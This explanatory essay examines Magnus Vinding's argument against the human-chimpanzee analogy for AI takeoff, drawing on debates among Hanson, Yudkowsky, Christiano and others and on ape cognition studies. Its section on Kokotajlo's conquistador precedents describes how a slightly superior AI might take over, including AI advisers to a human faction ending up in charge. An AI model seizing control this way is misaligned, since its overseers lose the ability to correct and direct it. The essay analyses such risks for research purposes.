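# Magnus Vinding's "Chimps, Humans, and AI: A Deceptive Analogy" and the debate over AI takeoff

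## What the essay argues and which comparison it rejects

The human-chimp analogy is the claim that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will exceed humans in power and understanding as much as humans exceed chimpanzees. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave a version of it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), where he foresaw a period as different from the human past as humans are from "the lower animals". Magnus Vinding's essay *Chimps, Humans, and AI: A Deceptive Analogy*, published in June 2020, rejects the analogy. Vinding argues that humans are powerful because they have language, culture and a stock of tools built up over many generations, and that going from none of these to some of them can happen only once. He concludes that the gap between chimpanzees and humans is a poor guide to the gap between humans and AI, and a poor reason to expect one AI system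 to suddenly outgrow the rest of the world.

Vinding studied mathematics at the University of Copenhagen, co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering in 2020, and left it in 2026 to do independent research, according to Vinding's *About* page. The essay follows Vinding's book *Reflections on Intelligence*, published in 2016, with another edition in 2024.

### Takeoff and takeover

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a local takeoff, which many writers call FOOM, one AI system or project improves so fast that it outgrows the rest of the world. Takeover means that AI systems gain decisive control over humanity's future. Either can happen without the other. A single system might outgrow every rival and still leave people in control of their future, or thousands of systems from competing firms, none of them far ahead, might together take control.

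The dispute over local takeoff was worked out in detail in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about it in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) consists mostly of those posts. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the results to itself, and emerges only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help people build better ones. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later Engelbart had lost most of the funding, and the team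 dispersed without having displaced much. Hanson argued that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a big community of builders and users. That gives reason to doubt that a small team of AI minds would fare better.

Yudkowsky found the comparison with Engelbart flabbergasting. He argued that an AI able to redesign itself would improve its own ability to make improvements, which neither human engineers nor natural selection had done much. He wrote that the resulting curve would be flat below some threshold of ability and go "FOOM" above it. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%. From the start, they also debated the rise of humans. When Hanson listed factors that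 let one competitor pull far ahead of the others, Yudkowsky added the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Vinding sides with Hanson on that question.

### Three claims in one comparison

The claim that AI will be to humans as humans are to chimpanzees may be about comprehension, meaning that humans will be no more able to follow what AI does than chimpanzees are to follow politics or science. It may also be about power. François Chollet, the inventor of the Keras software library, complained that believers in runaway AI treat intelligence as a superpower with almost supernatural effects. Yudkowsky (2017) answered in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, "A good description of a human from the perspective of a chimpanzee."

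Both often rely on a picture of intelligence as a single ladder. In Vinding's version, Einstein is at 100, an average person at 98, the village idiot at 90, chimpanzees at 60 and rats at 30. A future AI might be many hundreds of points above Einstein. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 paper, calls this assumption the "linear model of intelligence" and points out that talk of intelligence growing exponentially depends on it, since without a single ranking there is nothing to plot on the vertical axis. Vinding tests the ladder against chess ratings.

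Some of these claims could be true and others false. A country with ten times as many aircraft as its neighbour is more powerful but no harder to understand, and a mind could be baffling but weak. The essay is hard to judge largely because Vinding's best arguments concern comprehension and the speed of a single system, while many readers will care most about power.

### The argument in steps

Vinding does not set the argument out formally, but it runs roughly as follows.

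1. As individuals, humans differ from chimpanzees chiefly in that they can learn language, have a strong bent for learning from others, and cooperate closely within their own groups.
2. These traits made possible two things that chimpanzees lack: symbolic language, in which people can express and develop complex concepts, and cumulative technology, in which each generation improves the tools of the last.
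3. Both grew mostly between early humans and present-day humans, through culture, and not soon after the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees parted.
4. Each began with a step from nothing to something, and a step of that kind happens once.
5. So nobody should expect a better "brain" in one machine, by itself, to repeat the human rise.

Vinding calls a step from lacking something altogether to having it a "zero-to-one difference." In physics, for example, any educated person can learn about the likely future of the universe or the limits to space travel, while no chimpanzee can. But physicists already predict the motion of the planets very accurately, so a cleverer successor could improve those predictions only slightly. Vinding sees biology in a similar way, because people went from having no idea how species arise to the theory of evolution by natural selection, and further refinements can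 hardly match that.

Vinding grants that many animals use sticks and stones and that some shape simple tools, but only humans build on what their ancestors invented. They have turned wild land into fields and stored their knowledge in books and hard disks, which are more reliable than brains. Humans once got energy only from food, and they now harvest hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. Language and technology also improved each other, since books and telescopes added to knowledge and better knowledge led to better instruments. Vinding calls this history "recursive self-improvement", a phrase that writers on AI usually reserve for a machine that rewrites itself.

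Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from his book, uses the example of Intel, which he takes from the software engineer and author Ramez Naam. Intel's engineers design chips on computers, the new chips make the computers faster, and the faster computers take over more of the next design. This loop has run for decades without causing an intelligence explosion. If civilisation already improves itself in this way, an AI that joins in is taking part in an existing process, and will soon run into shortages of hardware and energy that it cannot overcome by thinking alone.

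Vinding's conclusion rests on two separate reasons, one stronger than the other. The historical reason is that human power came from networks of brains and the things those brains made, so a change inside a single brain explains less of it than people suppose. Vinding illustrates this elsewhere by imagining that everyone wakes up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more electricity, at least for a while. But Vinding (2017), in *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”*, grants that innate differences in intelligence are "clearly consequential in many contexts", and treats IQ as one of many parts of the ability to achieve goals.

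The historical reason is the one that bears directly on local takeoff, and its strength depends on how much of human achievement is due to biology. Vinding supposes that early humans could have learned modern mathematics if someone had taught them. If so, a difference between two kinds of brain determined which species could have such a culture, even though the results took thousands of years to appear. An AI would not have to wait that long, since the culture it needs is already written down. Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano have argued at length over what evolution implies about the speed of AI progress.

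### What follows from a first step

The other reason is the zero-to-one argument itself. A first step can, by definition, happen only once, but it is unclear why this should limit the steps that follow.

Suppose a capacity such as stored knowledge could be measured as a number. A rise from 0 to 1 is a gain of 1, but no finite ratio expresses it because it starts from zero. A rise from 1 to 1,000 is a gain of 999 and a thousandfold increase. The second gain is 999 times as large as the first by subtraction, but no later gain of any size can match the first by ratio. Vinding can therefore be right that nothing will match the original leap, and the next gain may still be as large as anyone fears.

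The step from harvesting no energy to harvesting some was something like the first campfire. Most of humanity's energy advantage over chimpanzees comes from the gradual growth between that campfire and the modern power grid. Vinding, however, counts the whole distance from no harvested energy to hundreds of quintillions of joules as the leap that nobody can repeat, and describes further increases as "merely quantitative differences". He treats knowledge the same way, counting everything from no conceptual models to every theory that people now have as one leap. Yet he also holds that both leaps unfolded gradually and have sped up in recent centuries. If that is right, improvements by degree produced most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees, and they can continue.

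To get from "the first step is over" to "later gains will be smaller", Vinding needs a further premise, that existing knowledge and technology are already close to their limits. This is plausible for planetary motion and for some machines. Vinding notes that most engines and generators already reach 15 to 40 percent of the efficiency that physics allows, which leaves room to improve them by a factor of between two and a half and about seven. But a limit on an engine's efficiency doesn't limit how many engines can be built, and Vinding can say only that the energy and equipment at hand would slow the building of more. That may well be true, but it is a claim about economic bottlenecks and needs economic evidence, which reasoning about zero and one cannot provide.

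Power is also a difficulty for Vinding's argument, because who wins a contest depends on the gap between the rivals at the time, not on whether they differ in kind. Hanson remarked in his debate with Yudkowsky that farmers displaced hunters just as humans had displaced chimpanzees. The hunters were displaced even though they had language and tools their ancestors had improved, and lacked nothing on Vinding's list.

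A LessWrong post, *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, starts from much the same thought as Vinding but reaches a more cautious conclusion. Its author observes that leopards kill chimpanzees even though chimpanzees are smarter. Among other animals there seems to be no general rule that the smarter species wins, so it looks as if humans crossed some qualitative divide. The author considers it "a genuinely open question" whether AI will open another. Several commenters thought a purely quantitative advantage might be enough. One wrote that it takes 20 to 30 years to train a human expert, while an AI could copy itself in seconds or minutes and could be an expert in every field at once. Another imagined waking up for only one day a month while everyone else lived as usual, and expected to be completely overwhelmed after a few such days, despite being able to talk, read and use every tool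 that the others can, and differing from them only in living about thirty times slower.

The same commenter added that the picture makes sense only if the whole world is full of fast AIs. This limitation supports Vinding, because humans may lose control in such a world even though no single system has outgrown all the rest. Hanson's history also supports him. Farming and industry spread less unequally than earlier innovations, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking between competitors. So Vinding may be right about local takeoff, even though the zero-to-one argument does not show that AI will lack the power to displace people.

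### Understanding a mind and predicting it

Vinding says more about comprehension, drawing on an older exchange between Vinge and Hanson. Vinge had suggested that future minds would be to humans as humans are to goldfish. Hanson answered in 1998, in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, that comprehension depends mostly on whether a mind can understand abstractly at all, and then on how much it knows about minds in general. He rejected a ranking in which no creature can understand a much cleverer one. Goldfish lack abstract understanding, while humans have it, along with whole sciences of mind to work with, from neuroscience to computer science. Hanson allowed that the best account of some future minds might need concepts nobody has yet developed, but saw little reason to think humans could not develop them or have them explained.

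Naam, whom Vinding quotes at length, makes the case with a Matrioshka Brain, a hypothetical computer built around a star. He points out that people can already calculate how much computing it could do in the star's lifetime. Matrioshka Brains at different stars could not exchange messages faster than light. Their resources would be finite, so game theory and evolutionary theory suggest that patterns of information inside them would compete. Chimpanzees know nothing comparable about human politics. Naam adds that humans before symbolic reasoning could not have understood life today, whereas people now can say a good deal about the world ten million years ahead.

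This is a good answer to the claim that AI will be as incomprehensible to humans as humans are to chimpanzees. It is a weaker answer to the worry that usually lies behind that claim. Someone could know how much a star-sized computer could compute, and that its parts will compete, without knowing what it will compute or which part will win. Hanson (1998) had conceded this in *Incomprehensible Minds*, writing that the ability to predict "fades out into a fog of possibilities" when many kinds of mind interact, though he urged people to work out what they could. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, commenting alongside Hanson in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, made the related point that people might have no intuitive grasp of what a far more advanced being's life is like and still predict many aspects of its behaviour. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, then made a weaker claim than the goldfish comparison,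 that some forms of progress would be "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

An example in Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet falls between the two positions. Yudkowsky suggests that someone in 1517 who was shown the design for an air conditioner could not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. People in 1517 had language, books and mathematics, so they were on the human side of every line that Vinding draws. Hanson and Vinding are right to the extent that a patient teacher could have explained the machine to these people in an afternoon, but could never have explained it to a chimpanzee. Without the teacher, though, they could not have seen what the design was for until the machine cooled a room. People supervising an AI need to recognise what a plan will do before the AI carries it out,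 and being able to understand an explanation afterwards is not enough.

### What Vinding takes from it

Vinding argues that the analogy makes people distrust what they already know about physics, economics and long-run trends, since a chimpanzee's theories would have been no use for predicting humans. Vinding thinks forecasters should instead rely on the best available theories and a close study of the past. Vinding takes what economists know about growth to suggest that a local takeoff is unlikely, and developed this case further in later writing. A 2021 interview with Gus Docker, *Magnus Vinding on reducing suffering*, also covered why progress in AI is likely to be gradual and distributed.

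Vinding thinks the mistake misdirects attention, because people who expect one machine to become suddenly and overwhelmingly competent will concentrate on that machine and neglect "broader factors, such as cultural and institutional developments". Time and money are limited, so too much emphasis on one set of risks means too little on others. Vinding insists that these points are "by no means a case for complacency about risks from AI" and asks only for an accurate picture of those risks.

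The essay is about local takeoff and does not directly discuss takeover. A reader could accept Vinding's whole argument, conclude that no single AI is likely to outgrow the world on its own, and still not know how likely it is that many AI systems, spread across the economy and improving with it, will come to control humanity's future. If humanity could lose control that way, institutions would matter even more than Vinding claims.

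## Does human evolution predict a sudden AI takeoff?

Human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains and are only three or four times as large, yet only humans have landed on the Moon. People who expect a sudden AI takeoff infer that modest changes can make a large difference to minds in general, so enlarging an AI or slightly improving its design might produce a similar jump, perhaps within weeks. Vinding replies that this does not fit the history, because most of the gap in ability opened between early and present-day humans, through culture.

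### What the growth of the brain can show

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) sets out the argument from brain evolution in detail. He asks whether a mind that uses its intelligence to make itself smarter gains enough from each improvement to keep improving itself.

The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and natural selection should settle on a brain size at which a little extra energy would add about as much to reproductive success in the brain as in the immune system. If a mutation then let the brain do the same work on 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20, and more thinking were of little benefit, brains would shrink and the saved energy would go elsewhere. Hominid brains instead grew about fourfold over five million years. Yudkowsky concludes that better wiring made additional brain tissue more beneficial, much as cheaper electric light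 can lead people to spend more on lighting in total. Over that period, better thinking continued to be beneficial, and it did not require a hundredfold increase in brain size.

This growth in brain size counts against the view that each step up in intelligence must be exponentially harder than the last, but it is much less relevant to the speed of a takeoff. In *New report*, the post announcing the paper, Yudkowsky warns against treating brain size as direct evidence of how intelligence scales with hardware. The growth also took millions of years. And natural selection favored traits that led to more surviving descendants, which is different from favoring power over the world; the mathematician John von Neumann, Yudkowsky's example of extreme human intelligence, had one child.

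### Dividing the credit

Seven years before Vinding's essay, Yudkowsky asked how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees is due to individual brains. There are far more humans than chimpanzees, and humans are much better at passing on what they learn. The more that humans' ability to build nuclear weapons is due to large populations and writing, the less it is due to better brains.

Yudkowsky presents the question as a debate. One side argues that the causes are inseparable, because chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. The other replies that a species can begin accumulating knowledge only once, so a better brain will not bring the same gain again. This is nearly the same as Vinding's zero-to-one argument.

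Much depends on how far past the threshold humans are. They pass on a small part of what they know, slowly, by talking and writing. AI systems might copy whole skills from one to another, and by that standard humans may be only 1 percent of the way to full sharing. But the first 1 percent might matter most. Yudkowsky's figures fit a crude model in which a civilisation's output is its population times the share of knowledge that its members pass on. In this model, a thousand minds that pass on 1 percent score 10, which beats a hundred million minds that pass on nothing. A thousand minds that share everything score 1,000, far less than the million scored by a hundred million minds at 1 percent. On these numbers, humans have already made the great gain. But two million minds that share everything would outscore those hundred million, and AI systems might become that numerous because software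 is easy to copy.

Yudkowsky also brings up the printing press. Its users already had speech and writing, so they were past the threshold, yet the gains that followed seem to have been much larger than those from writing or speech.

Some people think instead that humans crossed a threshold of generality, beyond which a mind can think about anything thinkable. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, this is a theorem, and the future has very fast computers but no superintelligences. Yudkowsky finds the idea less convincing than the one about communication, because some people can probably never understand linear algebra. If they were immortal and never bored, they could simulate von Neumann by hand on an endless paper tape without understanding what he understood. This is also a problem for Hanson's view that comprehension depends mostly on being able to think abstractly at all.

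Yudkowsky accepts that human ancestors crossed real thresholds, but is "extremely skeptical that all the big thresholds are already in our past". He points out that in a sense every gain happens only once, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, and that this is no reason to expect new gains to stop. Humans cannot expand onto new hardware, rewrite their own source code or carry out very long chains of reasoning without error.

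He accepts much of Vinding's history and rejects the forecast, but he has no measurement either. He suggests that humans might be 10 percent or 0.03 percent past a threshold, but nobody knows how to check this, and he concedes that growth records can hardly confirm or refute a one-time gain. A list of abilities that humans lack also doesn't show that any of them is worth as much as language was. A second great jump therefore remains possible, but his answer doesn't make it likely.

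### Selection for usefulness

In 2018 Christiano explained the human jump differently, in a passage that Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) quotes at length. Natural selection favoured the skills chimpanzees needed to live as chimpanzees, which overlap only a little with the skills needed for science, technology or passing on knowledge. Selection may therefore have left simple changes unused for millions of years, even though they would have made chimpanzees far better at technology. Even when such abilities would help a whole group, selection acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from teaching the next generation. AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness all the time. If a simple change makes a system much more useful, they will probably find it early, while the system is still weak.

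The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah illustrated the point with a physics student who one day needs abstract algebra and learns it quickly because of years of related mathematics. A graph of the student's skill at algebra would show a sudden leap, but a graph of their skill at physics, the subject they were working on, would not.

Christiano and Vinding both reject the inference from chimpanzees to a sudden AI takeoff, but for independent reasons. Vinding denies that a change in individual brains explains most of human power. Christiano can accept that a small change in the brain explains nearly all of it, because he attributes the suddenness of humanity's rise to evolution not having selected earlier for the abilities behind it. His argument would therefore hold even if Vinding's account of human history were wrong.

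Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be faster than anything in economic history. He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3 percent growth, doubling takes about 23 years. Ngo remarks that Christiano's takeoff is much faster than any mainstream view predicts.

Yudkowsky replied to Christiano in 2021, arguing that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the "brain tech" that humans have but less than a tenth of the impact, so an AI could have most of the parts of a powerful system without having much of its effect. He accepted that natural selection had not optimized for technology, but he was impressed that brains shaped by chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans could also design nuclear plants. He inferred that, somewhere among possible minds, a small change in design brings a very wide range of abilities, and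 that AI developers may also come across such a change.

This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that gradual progress in design must bring gradual progress in impact, but it attributes the impact to the brain, which Vinding disputes. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* quotes the writer David Chapman's observation that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. Those people had brains roughly as advanced as ours. Another commenter objects that early humans already depended on cooking and other food preparation they had to learn from each other, so they had already made much of the progress toward greater power. Even so, tens of thousands of years passed before farming began, and the brain alone can't easily explain that delay.

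Ngo tests Christiano's argument with two questions. Are there simple changes that would make chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture? And will humans continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems? He puts the probability of a yes at 50 percent for the first and 30 percent for the second. If Christiano's argument needs a yes to both, and the answers are independent, the combined probability is 15 percent. Ngo still moves only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because he thinks these questions cover a small part of what matters.

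Ngo's doubt about the first question comes partly from the mathematics of copying. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p* and the chain ends at the first failure, its expected length, counting the failed attempt, is 1/(1 − *p*). Raising fidelity from 90 to 95 percent doubles that length from 10 to 20, while raising it from 50 to 55 percent increases it only from 2 to about 2.2. Culture may therefore have been nearly useless to animals that copied badly and suddenly valuable to animals that copied well. In that case selection had little earlier benefit to act on, and the same steep curve could apply to AI systems. One reader objected that some skills are easier to copy than others, as catching a fish is easier to copy than building a house. The number of skills a group can keep may therefore rise smoothly as copying improves, even if each skill has its own sharp cutoff.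 Ngo agreed that the example is not conclusive.

On the second question he recalls that AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons*. An idea that researchers overlook while computing power grows may have a much larger effect when somebody finally tries it. Developers also choose a goal for a modern network and let training find the details, rather than designing it part by part, and they often choose a goal that is easy to measure. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 to predict text and hoped that wider abilities would follow. To that extent developers resemble natural selection more than Christiano suggests. Shah thought this missed the point, since even clumsy developers judge the finished system by how useful it is, which natural selection never did. Shah seems right that judging systems by usefulness removes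 much of the reason to expect a jump like the human one, though it does not guarantee that usefulness will grow smoothly.

### Learning that died with the learner

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks the rapid growth of human abilities had a specific cause that AI development lacks. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die. Only their genes pass to the next generation, and genes change very slowly. Pope supposes that a brain makes two learning updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. If culture preserves one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, knowledge builds up some 100,000 times faster than it did through genes. These figures are rough, but on this account human abilities could take off without any sudden improvement in the brain, because culture began to preserve some of what brains were already learning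 quickly.

AI companies do not waste learning on this scale. They put most of their computing power into training a few large models, rather than training billions of systems for a lifetime each, deleting them all, and slightly adjusting the design. Pope grants that they train each new model from scratch, but each generation uses so much more computing power that saving the earlier work would help little. If each model used ten times as much as the last, for example, all the earlier models together would have used only about a ninth as much as the newest.

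Of these arguments, Pope's gives Vinding the most useful support, because it identifies a cause that one can look for instead of relying on the idea of a step that cannot happen twice. Its weakness is that AI systems might also learn outside training. If millions of copies work out solutions on the job and forget them afterwards, a method for keeping and combining what they learn could make that learning accumulate, as culture did for humans. Nobody has shown that this learning would be anywhere near a billion times what training already provides. Pope allows that a fast takeoff could come from AI systems doing AI research or gathering their own training data, though he expects both to be less abrupt than the arrival of human culture.

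### A missing piece and a chain reaction

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) revives the older scenario in which a small team with very little computing power builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. Byrnes expects this from a new kind of AI that works more like a brain, and he thinks human intelligence has a fairly simple core. He guesses that once such a system does anything impressive, making it superintelligent might take only another 0 to 30 person-years of research.

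Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied that a simple core can take a long time to find. Someone could explain the core of a modern language model in about 30 pages, but finding it took many years of research. He added that the first brain-like systems might need a thousand times as much computing as a human brain to match top experts, and that developers would combine them with existing models, which would make the change more gradual. Another commenter argued that because natural selection works by small steps, each part of the human brain must have been useful when it appeared, so an AI with some of the parts should be useful too.

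That last argument is weaker than it looks because, as Christiano pointed out, each evolutionary step had to be useful for survival and reproduction, but not necessarily for science. Chimpanzees' brains, for example, serve them very well, but chimpanzees have never done any physics. Greenblatt's point about combining old and new systems avoids this problem because developers can start from models that are already useful for human purposes.

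Yudkowsky compares AI self-improvement to the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team produced in Chicago in 1942. Whether the reaction grew depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. The reaction dies away when *k* is below 1 and grows when *k* is above 1, so two nearly identical reactors, one at 0.999 and the other at 1.001, behave very differently. In the same way, an AI whose self-improvement dies out might be only a small step from one whose self-improvement keeps going, so Yudkowsky's account does not require a missing piece.

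But a *k* above 1 does not by itself determine the speed. Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006, and its reaction rate doubled every two minutes because a small share of its neutrons arrived late. With the same *k* and no delayed neutrons, the rate would have doubled every tenth of a second. For AI, the delay is the time between having an improvement and being able to use it to make the next, which is short for software changes and long for a new chip factory. Christiano imagines that AI might double the pace of the whole field's research, double it again six months later and again three months after that. This would still be a runaway process, but people would see it coming.

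### A culture of machines

Vinding attributes human power to what happened "between and around brains". If that is right, the right comparison for human civilisation is a large population of AI systems that learn from each other, and such a population might do far better than humans did. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* agrees with Vinding's main point, that a species either accumulates knowledge or doesn't, and adds that AI systems could build up their own culture faster than humans, but asks how fast.

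AI systems get a head start from humanity's recorded culture. Another commenter in the thread doubts that anyone could have got much out of a language model in 1950, even with modern computers and code, because there was no internet to train it on. This supports Vinding's account of where ability comes from.

AI systems can also think quickly. Yudkowsky calculates that if humans had talked nonstop for 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, they would have made about a trillion sequential remarks. A single processor from 2013 could perform a hundred trillion sequential steps in a day. Each step is much simpler than a remark, and Yudkowsky doubts that faster hardware will be the main cause of an intelligence explosion. Still, most laboratories close at night so that researchers can sleep, which suggests that thinking limits progress more than equipment does in many fields. Astronomy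 and particle physics are exceptions, because telescopes and accelerators already run around the clock.

Humans are also rather bad at combining their thoughts. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game of chess over the internet against a team of more than fifty thousand people, about five thousand of whom voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best members could have played alone, but Kasparov still won. AI systems that could pass each other whole skills might lose much less when they work together. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* agrees that AI systems could be much better at this, but finds it unclear how much difference it would make compared with the difference between accumulating knowledge and not accumulating it.

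Vinding's defenders can reply that all this describes many systems growing together, and so gives no reason to expect one machine to far outpace the rest of the world. That is fair, but a million copies of one model, all run by the same company, are still a single project. Whether their growth counts as a local takeoff depends on whether the company can keep what they learn to itself. Hanson made a related point in his debate with Yudkowsky. Early humans could not pass better brains to chimpanzees, because useful genes do not cross between species, so the improvement could spread only as humans did. Among humans, ideas spread across borders through imitation and talk. AI companies can also imitate each other, which makes a local takeoff less likely than the chimpanzee comparison suggests, unless one company grows faster than its ideas spread to the others.

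### Conquest without a leap

Even if no project gets far ahead, AI systems might still take over. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) disputes the view that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined, citing the Spanish and Portuguese conquerors of the early sixteenth century, who had far less.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec capital alone had more than 200,000 inhabitants. Cortés took the emperor hostage, lost the city to a revolt, and came back in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies, whom the Spanish later betrayed. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized its emperor too, and ruled through puppets, although the Spanish did not gain full control until 1572. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had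 about a thousand European soldiers when he took strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, and his opponents sometimes had more cannons.

Like the hunters whom farmers displaced, the losers in these wars already had language and technology built up over generations. Kokotajlo attributes the invaders' victories to somewhat better technology and to better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from experience. The Portuguese, for example, had been seizing African ports and building forts for more than a century. If he is right, a cultural advantage, the kind Vinding would expect, was enough to win these wars.

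The obvious objection is that disease helped the conquistadors. Smallpox swept through Mexico during the war, and the Incas were suffering from plague and civil war when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo first accepted this objection and limited his claim to times of chaos and disruption. He withdrew that limit after reading three long histories, and he reports in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall opinion had not changed. Afonso had no help from plague, but he took ports rather than whole empires, so he is a weaker precedent for taking over the world. Kokotajlo, who is not a historian, says the cases prove nothing about AI. They do show that a takeover can happen without overwhelming superiority, particularly when the defenders are divided.

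Kokotajlo applies this to a world in which AI advances gradually and people control most systems. An AI only slightly better than the others might still take over. It might not have to fight humans directly, since a human faction that relied on AI advisers could defeat its rivals and then find that the advisers were in charge.

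## What tests of apes and children, and chess ratings, show

If humans owe their power mainly to learning from each other, a preschool child should be about as good as a chimpanzee at most practical problems but much better at learning from other people. This prediction is based on what psychologists call the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which says that humans differ from other apes mainly in skills for learning from and with others. The rival view is that a larger brain makes humans better at everything, including memory, planning and reasoning about objects.

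### Sixteen tasks for three species

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, compared the two views by testing 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries in Africa and a care centre in Indonesia, and had grown up in close contact with people. The children had been talking for about a year. A human experimenter gave each participant the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. Ten tasks dealt with the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or using a rattling sound to locate it. Six dealt with other minds, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze.

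| Percentage of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Finding a reward by its noise | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Pointing to the right cup | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Grasping what someone was trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

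Children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, but the children scored twice as high on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues took this as strong support for the cultural intelligence hypothesis.

Both averages depend heavily on single tasks, however. The stick task was one trial, and without it the children lead the chimpanzees by 80 percent to 63 on the tasks about causes. Herrmann and colleagues allowed that humans might therefore specialize in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. On the social side, copying took up only three trials but counts for a third of the score. Without it, the children's lead shrinks from 38 points to 20. Copying matters most to Vinding's argument, though, so the children's large lead there supports it even if the overall social score exaggerates the gap.

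Age is a more serious problem. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and the oldest was 21. According to Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007), the researchers chose an age at which children have about the same physical skills as chimpanzees. The tie on physical tasks is partly a result of that choice, so it cannot show that human and chimpanzee brains are equally good with objects. Older children would do better, but they would also have had more years of talk and teaching, and nobody could tell how much of the improvement came from a maturing brain. The study does show that human social skills are far ahead before school begins, but not that later gains come only from using those skills.

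The apes also had to deal with an experimenter of another species. Herrmann and colleagues replied that earlier studies of the same social tasks had found no sign that this mattered, and that the children were shyer in the test than the apes. It is also unclear how much such tests measure. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* found that ravens performed at a similar level to apes, with far smaller brains. Either brain size matters less than people suppose, or short tasks with cups and rewards fail to measure much of what a large brain does.

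### The puzzle box

Cumulative culture requires people to improve what they learn as well as copy it. Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2011), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, built a puzzle box with three stages, each of which depended on the one before. Sliding a door released a poor reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to a better one, and turning a dial gave access to the best. The rewards were carrot, apple and grapes for chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys, and increasingly attractive stickers for children aged three and four. *Science* published the results in 2012.

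Four groups of chimpanzees had the box for 30 hours each, and only one of the 33 animals reached the last stage. In four more groups, the researchers trained one female to open the box completely, but this did not help the others much. No capuchin reached the last stage in 53 hours. Fifteen of 35 children reached it, working in eight groups for two and a half hours.

The children told each other what to do, copied each other and gave away stickers they had won, 215 times in all. No chimpanzee or capuchin voluntarily gave food to another. The 11 children who never copied others, received instruction or accepted a gift all failed to reach the last stage. Dean and colleagues concluded that these social abilities were directly responsible for cumulative culture.

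They had not tested children alone. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020), a team that included Dean, did so with the same box in *Skills and motivations underlying children’s cumulative cultural learning*. They gave 35 children up to 20 minutes each, and nine reached the last stage without help. Fifteen had reached it in groups, but the difference was not statistically significant. Being in a group helped more clearly at the first stage, which 19 of the solitary children failed, compared with eight of those in groups.

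This result is awkward for Vinding because a quarter of these preschool children solved in 20 minutes a problem that 32 of 33 chimpanzees had not solved in 30 hours. These children worked alone, so help from other children cannot explain the difference. Culture may still explain part of it, because the children understood the instructions and had probably seen buttons and dials before. Motivation may also explain some of it. National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t* quotes someone asking whether children would have been so easy-going if they had been working for candy. Even so, the result gives no reason to think that an individual child's brain contributes little.

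### A chimpanzee with a remarkable memory

To show that humans are not better at everything, Vinding says that chimpanzees have superior working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. The best-known evidence comes from Inoue and Matsuzawa's 2007 paper, *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*. Five numerals appeared briefly on a touch screen before white squares covered them, and the player had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. The shortest display lasted 210 milliseconds, too little time to look around the screen. A young chimpanzee called Ayumu got about 79 percent of these trials right, and none of nine university students came close. Ayumu's mother, Ai, did worse than the average student.

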